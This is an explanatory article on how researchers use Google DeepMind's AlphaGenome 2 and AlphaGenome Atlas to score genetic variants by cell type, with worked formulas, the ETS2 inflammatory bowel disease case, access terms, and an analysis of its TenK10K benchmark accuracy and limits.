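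The position has to come from the human assembly hg38. Google DeepMind notes that the prediction software inserts the letters the user supplies and doesn't require the reference allele to match the genome. A position copied from the older assembly hg19 could therefore produce a normal-looking prediction for a change in the wrong place.

With the variant at the centre of a million-letter window, the model can predict effects on genes up to about 524,000 letters away on either side. A gene outside the window gets no score, even if the variant affects it.

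The researcher then chooses the conditions, which should include the suspected cell type, one or two related cell types and, as a control, at least one cell type where the variant is expected to have no effect. A good control expresses the gene, because a variant can hardly lower the expression of a gene that is already silent.

It also helps to choose the conditions before seeing any scores. Suppose the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a researcher searches 300 unrelated conditions for the largest effect. The largest error would typically be about 0.06. The problem is smaller in practice because real conditions are related, but a striking score in an unexpected cell type still deserves some suspicion if it was the largest of several hundred.

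### From two predictions to a score

A prediction can contain a million numbers per track, most of them irrelevant to the variant. The software therefore applies a mask, which keeps only the positions that matter for a given measurement. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives the recommended masks:

| Measurement | Positions used | Does the score give a direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression from RNA coverage | The exons of each gene | Yes |
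| Bulk open chromatin, transcription factor binding | 501 letters around the variant | Yes |
| Single-cell open chromatin | 1,201 letters around the variant | Yes |
| Histone marks | 2,001 letters around the variant | Yes |
| DNA methylation | CpG sites in the 1,201 letters around the variant | Yes |
| Splice sites and how often cells use them | The whole gene | No |
| Contact maps | One million letters around the variant | No |

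Exons are the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA. For expression, the software averages the predicted RNA coverage over a gene's exons and takes a log ratio:

expression score = ln(mean for ALT + 0.001) − ln(mean for REF + 0.001).

A positive score means the alternative allele raises expression. A score of 0.26 is a rise of about 30%, because e<sup>0.26</sup> ≈ 1.30. The 0.001 prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. The same formula works for single-cell expression, with the gene's counts per million in place of its average coverage.

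For open chromatin, the software adds up the signal inside the mask:

accessibility score = log₂[(sum for ALT + 1) ÷ (sum for REF + 1)].

This is a base-2 logarithm, so a score of 1 means a doubling. A doubling has an expression score of 0.69, so the two scores need converting to percentages before they can be compared.

The recommended order is to sum the signal before taking the logarithm, which keeps faint background changes from outweighing the main peak. Suppose a mask contains two positions, with signals of 100 and 0 for the reference allele and 100 and 3 for the alternative. Summing first and adding 1 to each total gives log₂(104 ÷ 101) ≈ 0.04. Adding 1 and taking the logarithm at each position before summing the changes gives 2, because the second position's value rises from 1 to 4.

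The methylation score compares the log odds of methylation at each CpG site with and without the variant. If the variant lowers the methylated fraction from 0.8 to 0.5, the score is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) − ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ −1.39. The software leaves out any CpG site that the variant creates or destroys. This is a notable gap because C-to-T changes at CpG sites, which destroy the site, are among the most common mutations in the human genome.

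Insertions and deletions need an extra step because the two sequences have different lengths. The software lines up the alternative prediction with the reference, takes the highest signal across any inserted letters, and gives deleted letters a signal of zero. A deletion in open chromatin therefore lowers the accessibility score even if the remaining DNA stays just as open. For example, if every letter in the 501-letter mask has a signal of 1 and a variant deletes 50 of them, the score is log₂(452 ÷ 502) ≈ −0.15.

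Splicing scores measure the size of a change but not its direction. To produce a single ranking, Google DeepMind suggests combining the largest scores for splice sites, site usage and splice junctions, after dividing the junction score by five. This is probably because the junction score is a log ratio with no upper limit, while the other two are differences between fractions and can't exceed 1.

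### One variant in three cell types

Suppose a variant lies in a possible enhancer 100,000 letters from a gene, and a researcher suspects it acts in macrophages. The researcher uses T cells as a comparison and neurons as a control. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Macrophage | T cell | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean RNA coverage, REF | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| Mean RNA coverage, ALT | 2.60 | 0.51 | 0.0013 |
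| Expression score | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Open chromatin, REF | 399 | 49 | 9 |
| Open chromatin, ALT | 559 | 51 | 9 |
| Accessibility score | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0 |

In macrophages, the alternative allele raises predicted expression by 30% and accessibility by 40%. In T cells, the changes are only 2% and 4%.

The neuron has the second-highest expression score, seven times that of the T cell, although neurons barely express the gene. The gene's coverage in the neuron rose only from 0.0010 to 0.0013, which is too little to matter, but the score is a log ratio, so a small change in a small number can make it high. To help users spot this, Google DeepMind provides "active-allele" scores, which give the larger of the two alleles' signals instead of the difference between them. For expression, these would be 2.60, 0.51 and 0.0013, so the researcher could discard the neuron. The T cell is a more useful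 control because it expresses the gene.

The macrophage accessibility score covers 501 letters around the variant, while the macrophage expression score covers a gene 100,000 letters away. If both rise, the predictions are consistent with a simple explanation: the variant opens an enhancer, which raises the gene's expression. Comparing the scores checks whether this explanation makes sense, but they aren't independent evidence for it because both come from the same network.

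If only accessibility changes, the enhancer may control a gene outside the window, other enhancers may compensate, or the network may have missed the link between the enhancer and its gene. If only expression changes, the variant may alter the binding of a transcription factor without making the DNA more open, and the transcription factor scores could show this.

A change in splicing can also look like a change in expression. In a guide to AlphaGenome 1, Google DeepMind scores a variant on chromosome 22 in colon tissue, and the model predicts lower expression of the gene *APOL4* and a skipped exon. If a variant makes cells skip an exon that contains 20% of a gene's exon letters, the average coverage over the exons falls by 20% and the expression score is −0.22, even if the cell makes as many RNA molecules as before. The splicing scores can show which kind of change the model has predicted.

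To relate the result to a disease, the researcher has to check which allele raises the risk. Scores always compare the alternative allele with the reference, and either one can be the risk allele. If it is the reference allele here, the score of 0.26 means that the risk allele goes with lower expression in macrophages. A researcher who got this backwards would look for a drug that blocks the gene's product when patients may need more of it.

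AlphaGenome 2 gives only these raw scores, which measure the size of a predicted change. AlphaGenome 1 also ranks each score against those of common variants to show how unusual it is.

### Linking enhancers to genes

A variant score predicts the effect of one change in sequence. An enhancer-gene link predicts that a stretch of DNA controls a particular gene in a particular cell, whether or not that stretch contains a variant. Links help when a researcher knows that a variant lies in an enhancer but not which of several nearby genes the enhancer controls.

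There are two common ways to compute the link between an enhancer and a gene with a sequence-to-function model. One is to scramble or delete the enhancer in the input and measure how much the gene's predicted expression falls. This is easy to interpret, but it takes another pass through the network for every enhancer.

The other way uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change in response to a very small change in an input. For one gene in one condition, a single backward calculation through the network gives a gradient for every DNA letter in the window. Adding up the gradients within an enhancer, usually as absolute values, gives a score for its link to the gene.

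The invented T cells from earlier can illustrate this. Their gene had two enhancers, A and B, each of strength 2:

resting = 5 + 0.5 × A + 0.1 × B

activated = 5 + 0.5 × A + 0.6 × B

The gradient for B is 0.1 in resting cells and 0.6 in activated ones. Multiplying these gradients by B's strength gives link scores of 0.2 and 1.2. A's score is 1.0 in both states, so the gene's main enhancer switches from A to B when the cell is activated.

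Gradients can miss an enhancer when expression has reached a ceiling. Suppose two enhancers have strengths A and B, and expression equals A + B but can't exceed 3. If both strengths are 2, a tiny change to either doesn't alter expression, so both gradients are zero. Deleting the second enhancer would lower expression from 3 to 2 and reveal its link to the gene.

Google DeepMind says AlphaGenome 2's software can return gradients for inputs of 131,072 letters or the full million. Its *User guide* also lists enhancer arcs, the curved lines that connect enhancers with genes, as a plotting option.

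The standard experimental test for such links is CRISPR interference (CRISPRi). A disabled version of the CRISPR protein attaches to an enhancer and silences it without cutting the DNA, and researchers measure which nearby genes lose expression. AlphaGenome 1's tests included links from CRISPRi experiments (hyoo14, 2025, *AlphaGenome Advancing Regulatory Variant Effect Prediction with a Unified DNA Sequence Model*).

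To score a model on such data, researchers rank all the tested pairs by the strength of the predicted link. Suppose an experiment tests 1,000 enhancer-gene pairs and confirms 50. If the model's top 60 pairs include 40 of the confirmed ones, its precision is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. Random guesses would have a precision of 5%. Researchers repeat the calculation at every cut-off and summarise the results in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve.

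Distance is a better baseline than chance because enhancers often control the nearest gene, and a model can score well by learning little more than that. Distant enhancer-gene pairs are the harder and more useful part of the test. The nearest-gene rule would miss *ETS2*, for example, because it is the furthest of the candidate genes in its region.

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 links distant enhancers to genes better than fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 and specialised single-cell models do, and they call its performance state of the art. This is encouraging for the cell types tested, but there is much less experimental evidence on links in cells such as gut macrophages or neurons. Most published CRISPRi screens have used a few cell lines that are easy to grow, above all the leukaemia line K562.

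### The precomputed links and scores

Google DeepMind has already run AlphaGenome 2 on the variants most geneticists are likely to ask about. Gayoso and colleagues scored nearly 7 million common and trait-associated variants and predicted enhancer-gene links across the genome for hundreds of human cell types. These predictions are meant to help researchers identify a trait's putatively causal variants, the genes they affect, the direction of each effect and the cell states involved. Лищук notes that the predictions cover hundreds of conditions.

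Most laboratories would be unable to repeat this work because each condition needs its own passes. Scoring 7 million variants with two alleles each would take 4.2 billion passes, even for only 300 conditions.

A researcher with a new GWAS could look up every variant in a credible set and see whether one stands out, which gene it affects and in which cells. The links between enhancers and genes are a second way to connect the variant to a gene. If the variant's score and the link both point to the same gene, the prediction is at least consistent. The two can disagree, for example when the enhancer has a strong link to a gene but the variant is predicted to barely change that gene's expression. In that case, the variant may lie in a part of the enhancer that does not matter for the gene's expression.

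Looking for patterns across a whole trait may be more reliable than looking at single variants. If the likely causal variants for a disease mostly have their largest predicted effects in one cell type, errors in a few scores matter less. The analysis also needs a matched set of variants with no connection to the disease for comparison, because some cell types may show larger predicted effects for variants in general, for instance if their training data is better.

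Common variants make up most of the 4 to 5 million differences between a typical person's genome and the reference genome, so the set covers much of the variation in a typical genome. It will usually lack the rare variant that causes a family's inherited disease. Seven million is less than 0.1% of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes.

### The ETS2 case

The gene desert on chromosome 21 is a good test because the answer was already known. In 2024 experiments on inflammatory bowel disease, Stankey and colleagues had narrowed seven candidate variants to one, rs2836882, and linked the enhancer containing it to *ETS2*.

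To find out what the gene does, the group raised *ETS2* expression in resting macrophages. The cells became inflamed in much the same way as macrophages in the associated diseases, including higher expression of several genes whose products are already drug targets. MEK inhibitors, an existing class of drugs, strongly reduced this inflammation in laboratory-grown cells and in samples of patients' gut tissue.

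Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 the same seven variants. According to 文婷, the model identified the right one and correctly predicted which gene it affects and in which type of immune cell. Лищук writes that the model predicted that the variant lies in a distant regulatory sequence and makes *ETS2* overactive in gut macrophages. 文婷 also reports that James Lee, whose laboratory did the original work, told *Nature* the model took 30 minutes to reach an answer that had taken his group a year and a half of experiments.

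The risk allele in this case is the common one, and the reference genome usually carries the common allele. If it does so here, the alternative allele is the protective one, which lowers *ETS2* expression, so a correct expression score for it would be negative.

The 30-minute prediction did not reproduce everything learned from the year and a half of experiments. Geneticists had already used fine-mapping to narrow the region to seven candidate variants before the model scored them. The experiments also showed that PU.1 binds unequally to the two alleles in the same cells, which is evidence that a prediction can't replace. AlphaGenome 2 predicts that a variant raises *ETS2*, but it does not predict the findings that make the region interesting to a drug company, which are that more *ETS2* makes a macrophage inflammatory and that a MEK inhibitor would help.

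Even so, the prediction would have been useful at the start of the project. The group would have known which variant to test first and in which cells, and would have had reason to suspect the most distant gene.

The result is unlikely to be luck, because a random guess would get both the variant and the direction right only one time in 14, and would also have to pick the right gene and cell type. Selection is a more serious concern, because the developers knew the answer and could choose which cases to present. Even if the model were right about only one region in three, they could easily find a region where it had done well.

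The three parts of the answer also differ in difficulty. Identifying the cell type is the easiest, because AlphaGenome 2's training data include measurements of open chromatin and RNA in many immune cells. If an enhancer is open in macrophages and closed elsewhere, that pattern may have been in the training data. Linking the enhancer to a gene some 290,000 letters away is harder. Choosing among the seven variants is probably the best test of the three, because the training data contained no comparison between their alleles.

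A stronger test would be to choose a list of regions in advance, publish the predictions, and then do the experiments. Too few regions have known answers for a large test, though *ETS2* is one of the clearest that do.

文婷 reports that Google DeepMind has also applied the model to type 2 diabetes, to narrow down the candidate variants, genes and cells before experiments begin. The choice of tissue or cell state matters a lot for this disease because its risk variants can act in the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, in liver, in fat or in muscle. The same allele might raise a gene's expression in one of these tissues and lower it in another. The predicted effect of the variant associated with severe COVID-19 varied even within a single cell type, and was larger in vaccine-activated T cells. Both examples are less informative than *ETS2*, where experiments had already identified the variant,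 the gene and the direction of effect.

### When to use AlphaGenome Atlas instead

In September 2026, two months before releasing AlphaGenome 2, Google DeepMind published AlphaGenome Atlas, a collection of AlphaGenome 1's predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. It takes up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and the AlphaGenome Atlas team describes it as more than 30 times larger than the AlphaFold Database, the company's collection of predicted protein structures.

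Each variant has thousands of predicted effects across hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues. The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score condenses these predictions into one number. It also draws on AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model for variants that alter proteins, so it can rank coding and non-coding variants on one scale. A breakdown shows how much each kind of evidence, such as splicing, chromatin accessibility or conservation between species, added to the score.

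The main table of AVI scores is an 88.5-gigabyte download that a laboratory can use to annotate all the variants in a person's genome, according to Switzerland Omics (2026). The table gives each score in raw form and on a PHRED scale, where 10 normally marks the top 10% of variants, 20 the top 1% and 30 the top 0.1%. The top 1% would still include 90 million of the 9 billion variants.

The Atlas is well suited to studying rare diseases, because a patient may have thousands of candidate variants and the relevant cell type may be unknown. Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues used the AVI score to find a variant that earlier research had overlooked in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. The predictions suggested that the variant created a false splice site. The AlphaGenome Atlas team reports that experiments confirmed this and showed similar effects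 for nearby variants.

Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter used the Atlas to group rare variants with similar predicted effects in data on more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. In a sample of that size, a variant with an allele frequency of 0.1% has about 100 carriers, and rarer ones have only a handful, so pooling variants gives a study more carriers to compare. Hawkes found 22% more non-coding associations this way. He also looked for variants that affect body mass index among the 1% of non-coding variants with the highest predicted impact, and found 19 regions.

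The Atlas catalogues more than 2,500 short DNA patterns that recur across the genome, along with their locations. The catalogue can help identify the transcription factor whose binding site a variant disrupts. A user could do the same for one region by scoring every possible single-letter substitution in it, but a region of 256 letters requires 768 scores.

AlphaGenome 2 is the better choice for a variant that acts only in a particular cell state. The Atlas inherits AlphaGenome 1's difficulty in separating related cell types, and the AVI score isn't specific to any cell type. A variant with a large effect in one rare cell type could therefore rank below a variant with moderate effects everywhere. The Atlas also covers only single-letter substitutions. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools* recommends running the model itself for insertions and deletions, or for scores on individual tracks.

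| Task | Best starting point |
|---|---|
| Rank every single-letter variant in a patient's genome | AlphaGenome Atlas |
| Look up a common variant from a GWAS by cell type | AlphaGenome 2's precomputed scores |
| Score a rare variant, insertion or deletion in a chosen cell type | AlphaGenome 2 |
| Score a variant in a new cell state, using the researcher's own cells | AlphaGenome 2 |

### Access and terms

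Researchers use AlphaGenome 2 through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model on Google's computers. Version 2.0.0 of the API is free for non-commercial research, as 박정환 (2026) notes in *AlphaGenome 2 출시*, a post on the PyTorchKR forum. Interactive tutorials run in a web browser through Google Colab. According to 文婷, DeepMind also plans a set of AlphaGenome 2 "skills" for Antigravity, its platform for AI agents, so that an agent can run the model as one step in a longer analysis.

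In its terms of service, Google DeepMind forbids users to train other machine learning models on the API's outputs or the Atlas scores, or to use either for clinical decisions. The ban on training matters to academic groups as well as companies, because a common way to improve variant prediction is to train a simple model on the scores of a larger one. Avsec and colleagues did this with AlphaGenome 1.

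Лищук notes that companies can apply to a private preview of AlphaGenome 2. Google DeepMind directs commercial users of AlphaGenome to Google Cloud, where customers could already run AlphaGenome 1 on rented hardware. Google Cloud tells them to check first that they have enough quota for specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or A100.

Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, published before AlphaGenome 2's release, describes the free API as well suited to analyses that need thousands of predictions, but probably unsuitable for more than a million. A follow-up of 100 variants in 20 conditions needs only 2,000 predictions, while scoring 4 million variants from one person's genome would exceed a million even in a single condition.

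Google DeepMind plans to release the model's source code and weights after its paper is formally published, according to 박정환. Until then, outside researchers can test the model's predictions, but they can't inspect its internal calculations, fine-tune it or run it offline. Running it offline would matter to hospitals that aren't allowed to send patients' genetic data to an outside company's servers, although the ban on clinical use would still limit them to research.

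## How accurate the predictions are

The main test of AlphaGenome 2's variant predictions uses TenK10K, a study of how differences between people's genomes affect gene expression in blood cells. When the cut-off is set so that 90% of the variants it reports are correct, AlphaGenome 2 finds 30% of the variants thought to be causal, compared with 16% for AlphaGenome 1 fine-tuned on single-cell data.

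### The TenK10K study

In the first phase of TenK10K, researchers sequenced the whole genomes of 1,925 people and the RNA of more than 5 million of their blood cells, which they assigned to 28 immune cell types. That is about twice as many donors and four times as many cells as OneK1K. The average donor supplied around 2,600 cells, which would be about 90 of each type if all the types were equally common. But some T cells are very common in blood and other immune cells are scarce, so the rarer types have much less data.

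Whole-genome sequencing is useful here because fine-mapping can identify a causal variant only if that variant is in the data. The OneK1K genotypes were partly imputed, meaning that researchers measured selected positions and used statistics to fill in the rest. If they fill in the causal variant wrongly or leave it out, fine-mapping may identify a nearby variant as causal instead.

TenK10K's researchers mapped eQTLs with a method called SAIGE-QTL, which works on the counts from individual cells instead of adding them up into a pseudobulk for each donor. In simplified form, its model for one gene in one cell type is

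log(expected count) = log(all molecules in the cell) + *a* + *b* × (copies of the allele) + donor effect.

The actual counts vary randomly around the expected count, following a Poisson distribution. If *b* is 0.1, each copy of the allele raises expression by about 10.5%, because e<sup>0.1</sup> ≈ 1.105. The donor effect accounts for the many reasons besides this variant that cells from one person resemble each other. Without it, the method would treat 500 cells from one donor almost as if they came from 500 people. Working with individual cells also accounts for how much data each donor supplied, whereas a simple pseudobulk analysis can give a donor with five cells as much weight as one with 500.

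*Efficient and accurate mixed model association tool for single-cell eQTL analysis* applies the method to OneK1K. The researchers tested variants with an allele frequency above 5% that lay within a million letters of a gene, and corrected for sex, age and ancestry. They found eQTLs for 5,894 genes, and 42% of these genes had an eQTL in only one cell type. *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases* reports 154,932 eQTLs for common variants across the 28 cell types in TenK10K, which is larger than OneK1K.

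### How eQTLs become a test

Benchmark designers use fine-mapping to separate the causal variants in an eQTL study from their neighbours. They usually count a variant as causal if its estimated probability of being causal is high, such as above 0.9, and choose controls from variants with a very low probability. The controls often lie about as far from a gene as the causal variants do, so that a model can't succeed just by scoring variants near the gene's start higher.

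In an invented example, fine-mapping of different signals near a gene gives four variants probabilities of 0.97, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.001 of being causal. The first would count as causal and the last could be a control. Designers would leave out the middle two because people nearly always inherit them together, so the data can't show which is the cause.

The model then scores each variant for its effect on a gene in a given cell type, using the DNA and the condition but no information about the donors. If the causal variants mostly get larger scores than the controls, the model has predicted effects from the sequence that geneticists needed data from nearly 2,000 people to detect.

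AlphaGenome 2's sequence network trained only on the reference genomes, so it could not have memorised the effects of the test variants. Its training data may have included the DNA around a test gene and measurements of that gene, but the model still had to predict what would happen if a letter changed.

Some eQTLs are too far from their genes for AlphaGenome 2 to predict their effects. The model's window extends about half a million letters on either side of a variant, while eQTL studies often search up to a million letters from a gene. Most known eQTLs are much closer to their genes.

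### The main results

| Test on TenK10K | AlphaGenome 1, fine-tuned on single-cell data | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Putatively causal variants recovered at 90% precision | 16% | 30% |
| Score for the direction of effects on genes | 23% | 43% |

文婷 describes the second row as the ability to judge whether a variant makes a gene more or less active. This is probably the measure that Avsec and colleagues used for AlphaGenome 1, the share of eQTLs recovered when the cut-off is set so that 90% of the predicted directions are right. It can't be the share of all directions that the model gets right, because randomly guessing between the two directions would score about 50%.

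If so, AlphaGenome 2 would make a confident prediction for 430 of every 1,000 eQTLs and get the direction right for 387 of them. Fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 would make 230 such predictions and get 207 right. Both models also predict a direction for the remaining eQTLs, but less reliably.

Predicting the direction is easier in one respect than finding the causal variant. The test starts from variants already thought to be causal, so the model doesn't have to separate them from controls. That may be why the scores in the second row are higher.

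Single-cell eQTLs also seem harder to predict than bulk ones. AlphaGenome 1 recovered 41% of the bulk eQTLs from GTEx by its direction measure, while the fine-tuned version recovered 23% of the single-cell eQTLs. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different variants and perhaps different cut-offs. Still, a drop is unsurprising, since single-cell measurements are noisier and the model has to predict the effect in a particular cell type.

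### Why the choice of opponent matters

The original AlphaGenome 1 has no output for many of the 28 cell types, so it would have been a weak baseline in this test. Fine-tuning it on single-cell data made the comparison fairer. Because both models had then been trained on single-cell data, having such data can't by itself explain the gain from 16% to 30%.

Both the network and the training data changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. The developers' ablation suggests that early conditioning helps, but the TenK10K result alone can't show how much.

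Someone who has been using AlphaGenome 1 without fine-tuning it might see a larger improvement than these figures show. Few geneticists have the time or computing power to fine-tune a model of this size.

AlphaGenome 2 also outperformed specialised models trained on the target single-cell datasets. Gayoso and colleagues give one figure for its advantage over both these models and fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1, a doubling of recall. If that figure applies to each comparison, the specialised models' recall was also no higher than about 16%.

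Developers who compare their own model with others may put more effort into getting good results from their own. That is less of a concern here than usual. The main comparison was with Google DeepMind's own earlier model, and Alexander Karollus, one of AlphaGenome 2's lead authors, also worked on the single-cell model scooby with Hingerl and colleagues, so the team knew how to run such models well.

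### What 30% recall means for a researcher

Precision is the share of reported variants that are causal, so at 90% precision, one non-causal variant is reported for every nine causal ones. The table applies this to a test with 1,000 causal variants.

| Out of 1,000 causal variants | AlphaGenome 1, fine-tuned | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 160 | 300 |
| Missed | 840 | 700 |
| Controls wrongly reported | about 18 | about 33 |

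AlphaGenome 2 finds 140 more causal variants, with about 15 more false positives. It still misses 700 because its scores for them are too weak to distinguish them from the controls.

AlphaGenome 2 gives a usable answer nearly twice as often as AlphaGenome 1. Both models have the same precision, so a variant that AlphaGenome 2 reports is no more likely to be causal than one that AlphaGenome 1 reports.

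The 90% figure also depends on how many controls the test contains. Suppose that a researcher keeps the same cut-off but applies it to a set with ten times as many controls for each causal variant. The model still finds 300 of the 1,000 causal variants, but now there are about 333 false alarms instead of 33:

precision = 300 ÷ (300 + 333) ≈ 47%.

The model tells the two groups apart as well as before, but it has ten times as many chances to make a mistake. Fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 would have about 178 false alarms and 160 correct answers, so its precision would also fall to 47%.

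It is easier to see the pattern in odds. At 90% precision, the odds that a reported variant is causal are 9 to 1. Multiplying the number of controls by *k* divides those odds by *k*:

precision = (9/*k*) ÷ (1 + 9/*k*).

With 100 times as many controls, the precision would be only about 8%. A researcher can restore the precision by raising the cut-off, but will then find fewer than 300 of the causal variants. A cut-off from a benchmark is therefore unsuitable for searching a whole genome, where nearly all the variants have no effect on the gene being studied.

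### Using a score on a short list

Most researchers would apply the model to a credible set, where a larger share of the variants are causal. Suppose a set has seven equally likely candidates, as the *ETS2* region did before experiments. Assume also, for this example, that the benchmark had equal numbers of causal variants and controls. The model would then score 30% of causal variants and 3.3% of controls above the cut-off, so a causal variant would be nine times as likely as a control to score that high.

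Each candidate starts with odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of 14%. A high score multiplies the odds by nine:

(1/6) × 9 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

A low score changes much less. The model gives low scores to 70% of causal variants and 96.7% of controls, so the odds are multiplied by only 0.70 ÷ 0.967 ≈ 0.72:

(1/6) × 0.72 ≈ 0.12, which is a probability of 11%.

A low score from AlphaGenome 2 therefore lowers a candidate's probability only from 14% to 11%, which is too small a change to justify ruling it out. If one candidate scores high and the other six score low, the high scorer's probability rises a little further, to about 67%, provided that the model's errors on the seven variants are independent.

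These numbers probably overstate the model's accuracy on a real credible set. The non-causal variants in the set may lie in the same enhancer as the causal one, where a changed letter is more likely to score highly than a change in an ordinary control. On the other hand, the factor of nine is an average across scores above the cut-off, and a score far above it is stronger evidence than one just over it.

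### Chromatin accessibility

Gayoso and colleagues also report substantially better predictions of how variants affect chromatin accessibility in particular cell types. The natural test is to compare these predictions with chromatin accessibility QTLs (caQTLs), places where a variant is statistically associated with how open a stretch of DNA is.

A TenK10K conference abstract in *Lightning Talk GENEMAPPERS 2026* (2026) describes chromatin profiles of 3.5 million blood cells from 1,042 donors. The researchers found 440,996 regions of open chromatin across 28 immune cell types and mapped 243,273 caQTLs, 60% of which they classed as specific to a cell type.

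A variant's effect on accessibility (how open the DNA is) should be easier to predict than its effect on expression. Variants that change accessibility usually do so nearby, often by altering a binding site, so the model mainly needs the surrounding sequence. To predict a change in expression, it must also determine which gene the region controls and how much that gene depends on it. Success on caQTLs, which are variants associated with differences in accessibility, is good evidence that a model can recognise the binding sites that matter in a cell type, but not that it can connect them to genes.

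Not all of AlphaGenome 2's outputs improved as much as its predictions of gene expression and accessibility. Splicing predictions, for example, gained little from the single-cell training data, so a geneticist with a suspected splicing variant has less reason to expect a large improvement over AlphaGenome 1.

### Telling cell types apart

A model could do fairly well on TenK10K without being good at distinguishing cell types. If a variant has the same effect in all 28 cell types, predicting the average effect in immune cells is enough. About half of the genetic effects in TenK10K appeared in only one or a few cell types, which means many of the others are shared more widely. Whether a model scores lower for ignoring the differences depends on the controls. If each control is a different variant, predicting that a variant that is causal in monocytes has no effect in T cells doesn't improve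 the model's score.

A more direct test asks whether a model can predict how a gene's expression differs between two conditions. For each gene held back from training, developers can compare the predicted and measured values of

change = log₂(expression in condition 2 ÷ expression in condition 1).

Лищук reports that AlphaGenome 2 is better than AlphaGenome 1 at predicting how gene expression changes as a stem cell develops into a particular type of mature cell. These changes are hard to predict because the cells change gradually, and neighbouring stages express most genes at similar levels. As an invented example, suppose a gene's expression rises from 50 to 200 as a cell matures, a change of 2 on the log2 scale. A model that predicts 100 at both stages estimates the average level reasonably well but misses the change completely.

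Better predictions of these changes are encouraging for work on cell states, but they are predictions about the reference sequence. A model can make those accurately and still mispredict the effects of variants, as the example of the merged enhancers showed.

### An outside benchmark of AlphaGenome

*BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that could help design DNA, provides independent evidence about the problem AlphaGenome 2 is meant to solve. It appeared in the same month as AlphaGenome 2 and tests what is apparently the first version of AlphaGenome.

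One test compared AlphaGenome's predictions with laboratory measurements of the effects of mutations in two cell lines, HepG2 (from a liver cancer) and K562 (from a leukaemia). The mutations were in 128 regulatory elements. The correlation was 0.532 for a mutation's average effect in the two lines, but only 0.398 for the difference between its effects in each. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about 28% for the average and 16% for the difference.

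Differences between HepG2 and K562 cells should be relatively easy to predict, because the cells come from very different tissues and laboratories have run more assays on them than on almost any other human cells. Two kinds of memory T cell are much more alike, so the differences between them should be harder to predict.

Some of the gap between 0.532 and 0.398 may come from the measurements, though. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another removes much of the signal they share but none of the noise. If both measurements have the same reliability *R* (the share of their variation that is real) and correlate with each other at *r*, the reliabilities of the average and the difference are

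average: (*R* + *r*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

difference: (*R* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *R* were 0.9 and *r* were 0.7, the average would have a reliability of 0.94 and the difference only 0.67. Even a perfect model's correlation with a measurement cannot exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability, which is 0.97 for the average and 0.82 for the difference. With these invented values, noise would explain more than half of the gap in AlphaGenome's results. The same problem affects any benchmark of differences between cell types, including those for AlphaGenome 2.

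Another test in *BEND 2.0* covers 5,782 held-out genes in 51 GTEx tissues. AlphaGenome's predictions of expression across tissues had a correlation of 0.775 with the measurements, compared with 0.594 for NTv3, another DNA model. The researchers also checked whether a predicted expression profile could identify the right tissue among the 51. AlphaGenome's profiles identified 35 tissues correctly (68.6%), and NTv3's identified 23. A simple statistical model based on counts of short DNA sequences identified four, and guessing would identify one on average.

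AlphaGenome 1 was therefore already fairly good at distinguishing tissues. This makes it a respectable baseline for AlphaGenome 2, but tests on whole tissues may not show much of the new model's advantage. Running the HepG2 and K562 test on AlphaGenome 2 would be more informative, and outside groups can already do so through the free API.

### The limits of the blood benchmark

AlphaGenome 2 is most likely to do well in blood, because immune cells are among the best-measured cells in the body. Recall could be considerably lower than 30% in a cell type from the kidney or the developing brain with few donors and hardly any chromatin data. GTEx covers many more tissues than TenK10K, but its bulk eQTLs can't be used to test predictions for a particular cell type within a tissue.

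The benchmark also tests predictions for cell types more than for cell states. Blood from people who are not acutely ill contains mostly unstimulated immune cells, so the benchmark probably lacks eQTLs that appear only during inflammation or infection. Much less evidence supports the model's predictions for these states, and it comes from examples such as the vaccine study.

The labels contain errors too. If fine-mapping gives a variant a 92% probability of being causal, and that estimate is accurate, there is still an 8% chance that the variant is not causal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 variants labelled as causal are not, and that the model correctly flags none of them. Its true recall would be 300 out of 950, or 32%, instead of 30%. Controls can also be mislabelled. If 10 of the 33 false alarms were causal variants that fine-mapping had missed, the true precision would be 310 ÷ 333, or 93%,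 instead of 90%. In both hypothetical cases, the errors make the model look slightly worse than it is.

The selection of variants probably has the opposite effect, and a larger one. A variant gets a high fine-mapping probability if it has a clear effect and few closely correlated neighbours. Strong effects are probably also easier for a model to predict. The test leaves out the unresolved cases, for which geneticists most need help. These are the majority in disease studies, where fine-mapping can narrow only about 10–20% of associated regions to a single variant.

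In TenK10K, researchers found signs that rare variants affect the expression of 47% of the genes they tested. But they combined the variants near each gene, so the results don't show which variants were responsible and can't easily be used as a benchmark. AlphaGenome 2 could predict the effects of rare variants more accurately than those of common ones, because natural selection tends to keep variants with large harmful effects rare, and large effects should be easier to predict. The TenK10K results for common variants can't confirm this.

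## Where the predictions go wrong and how to check them

Most of what outside researchers know about these errors comes from AlphaGenome 1, because AlphaGenome 2 is new. Errors caused by a vague description of the cell should be rarer in the new model. But both models were trained on one human and one mouse genome, and users should assume that the errors this causes remain until someone shows otherwise.

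### When a gene loses its promoter

A gene without a working promoter should produce almost no RNA, unless it has a second promoter. A sequence model might predict the loss of activity at the promoter but still predict RNA along the rest of the gene.

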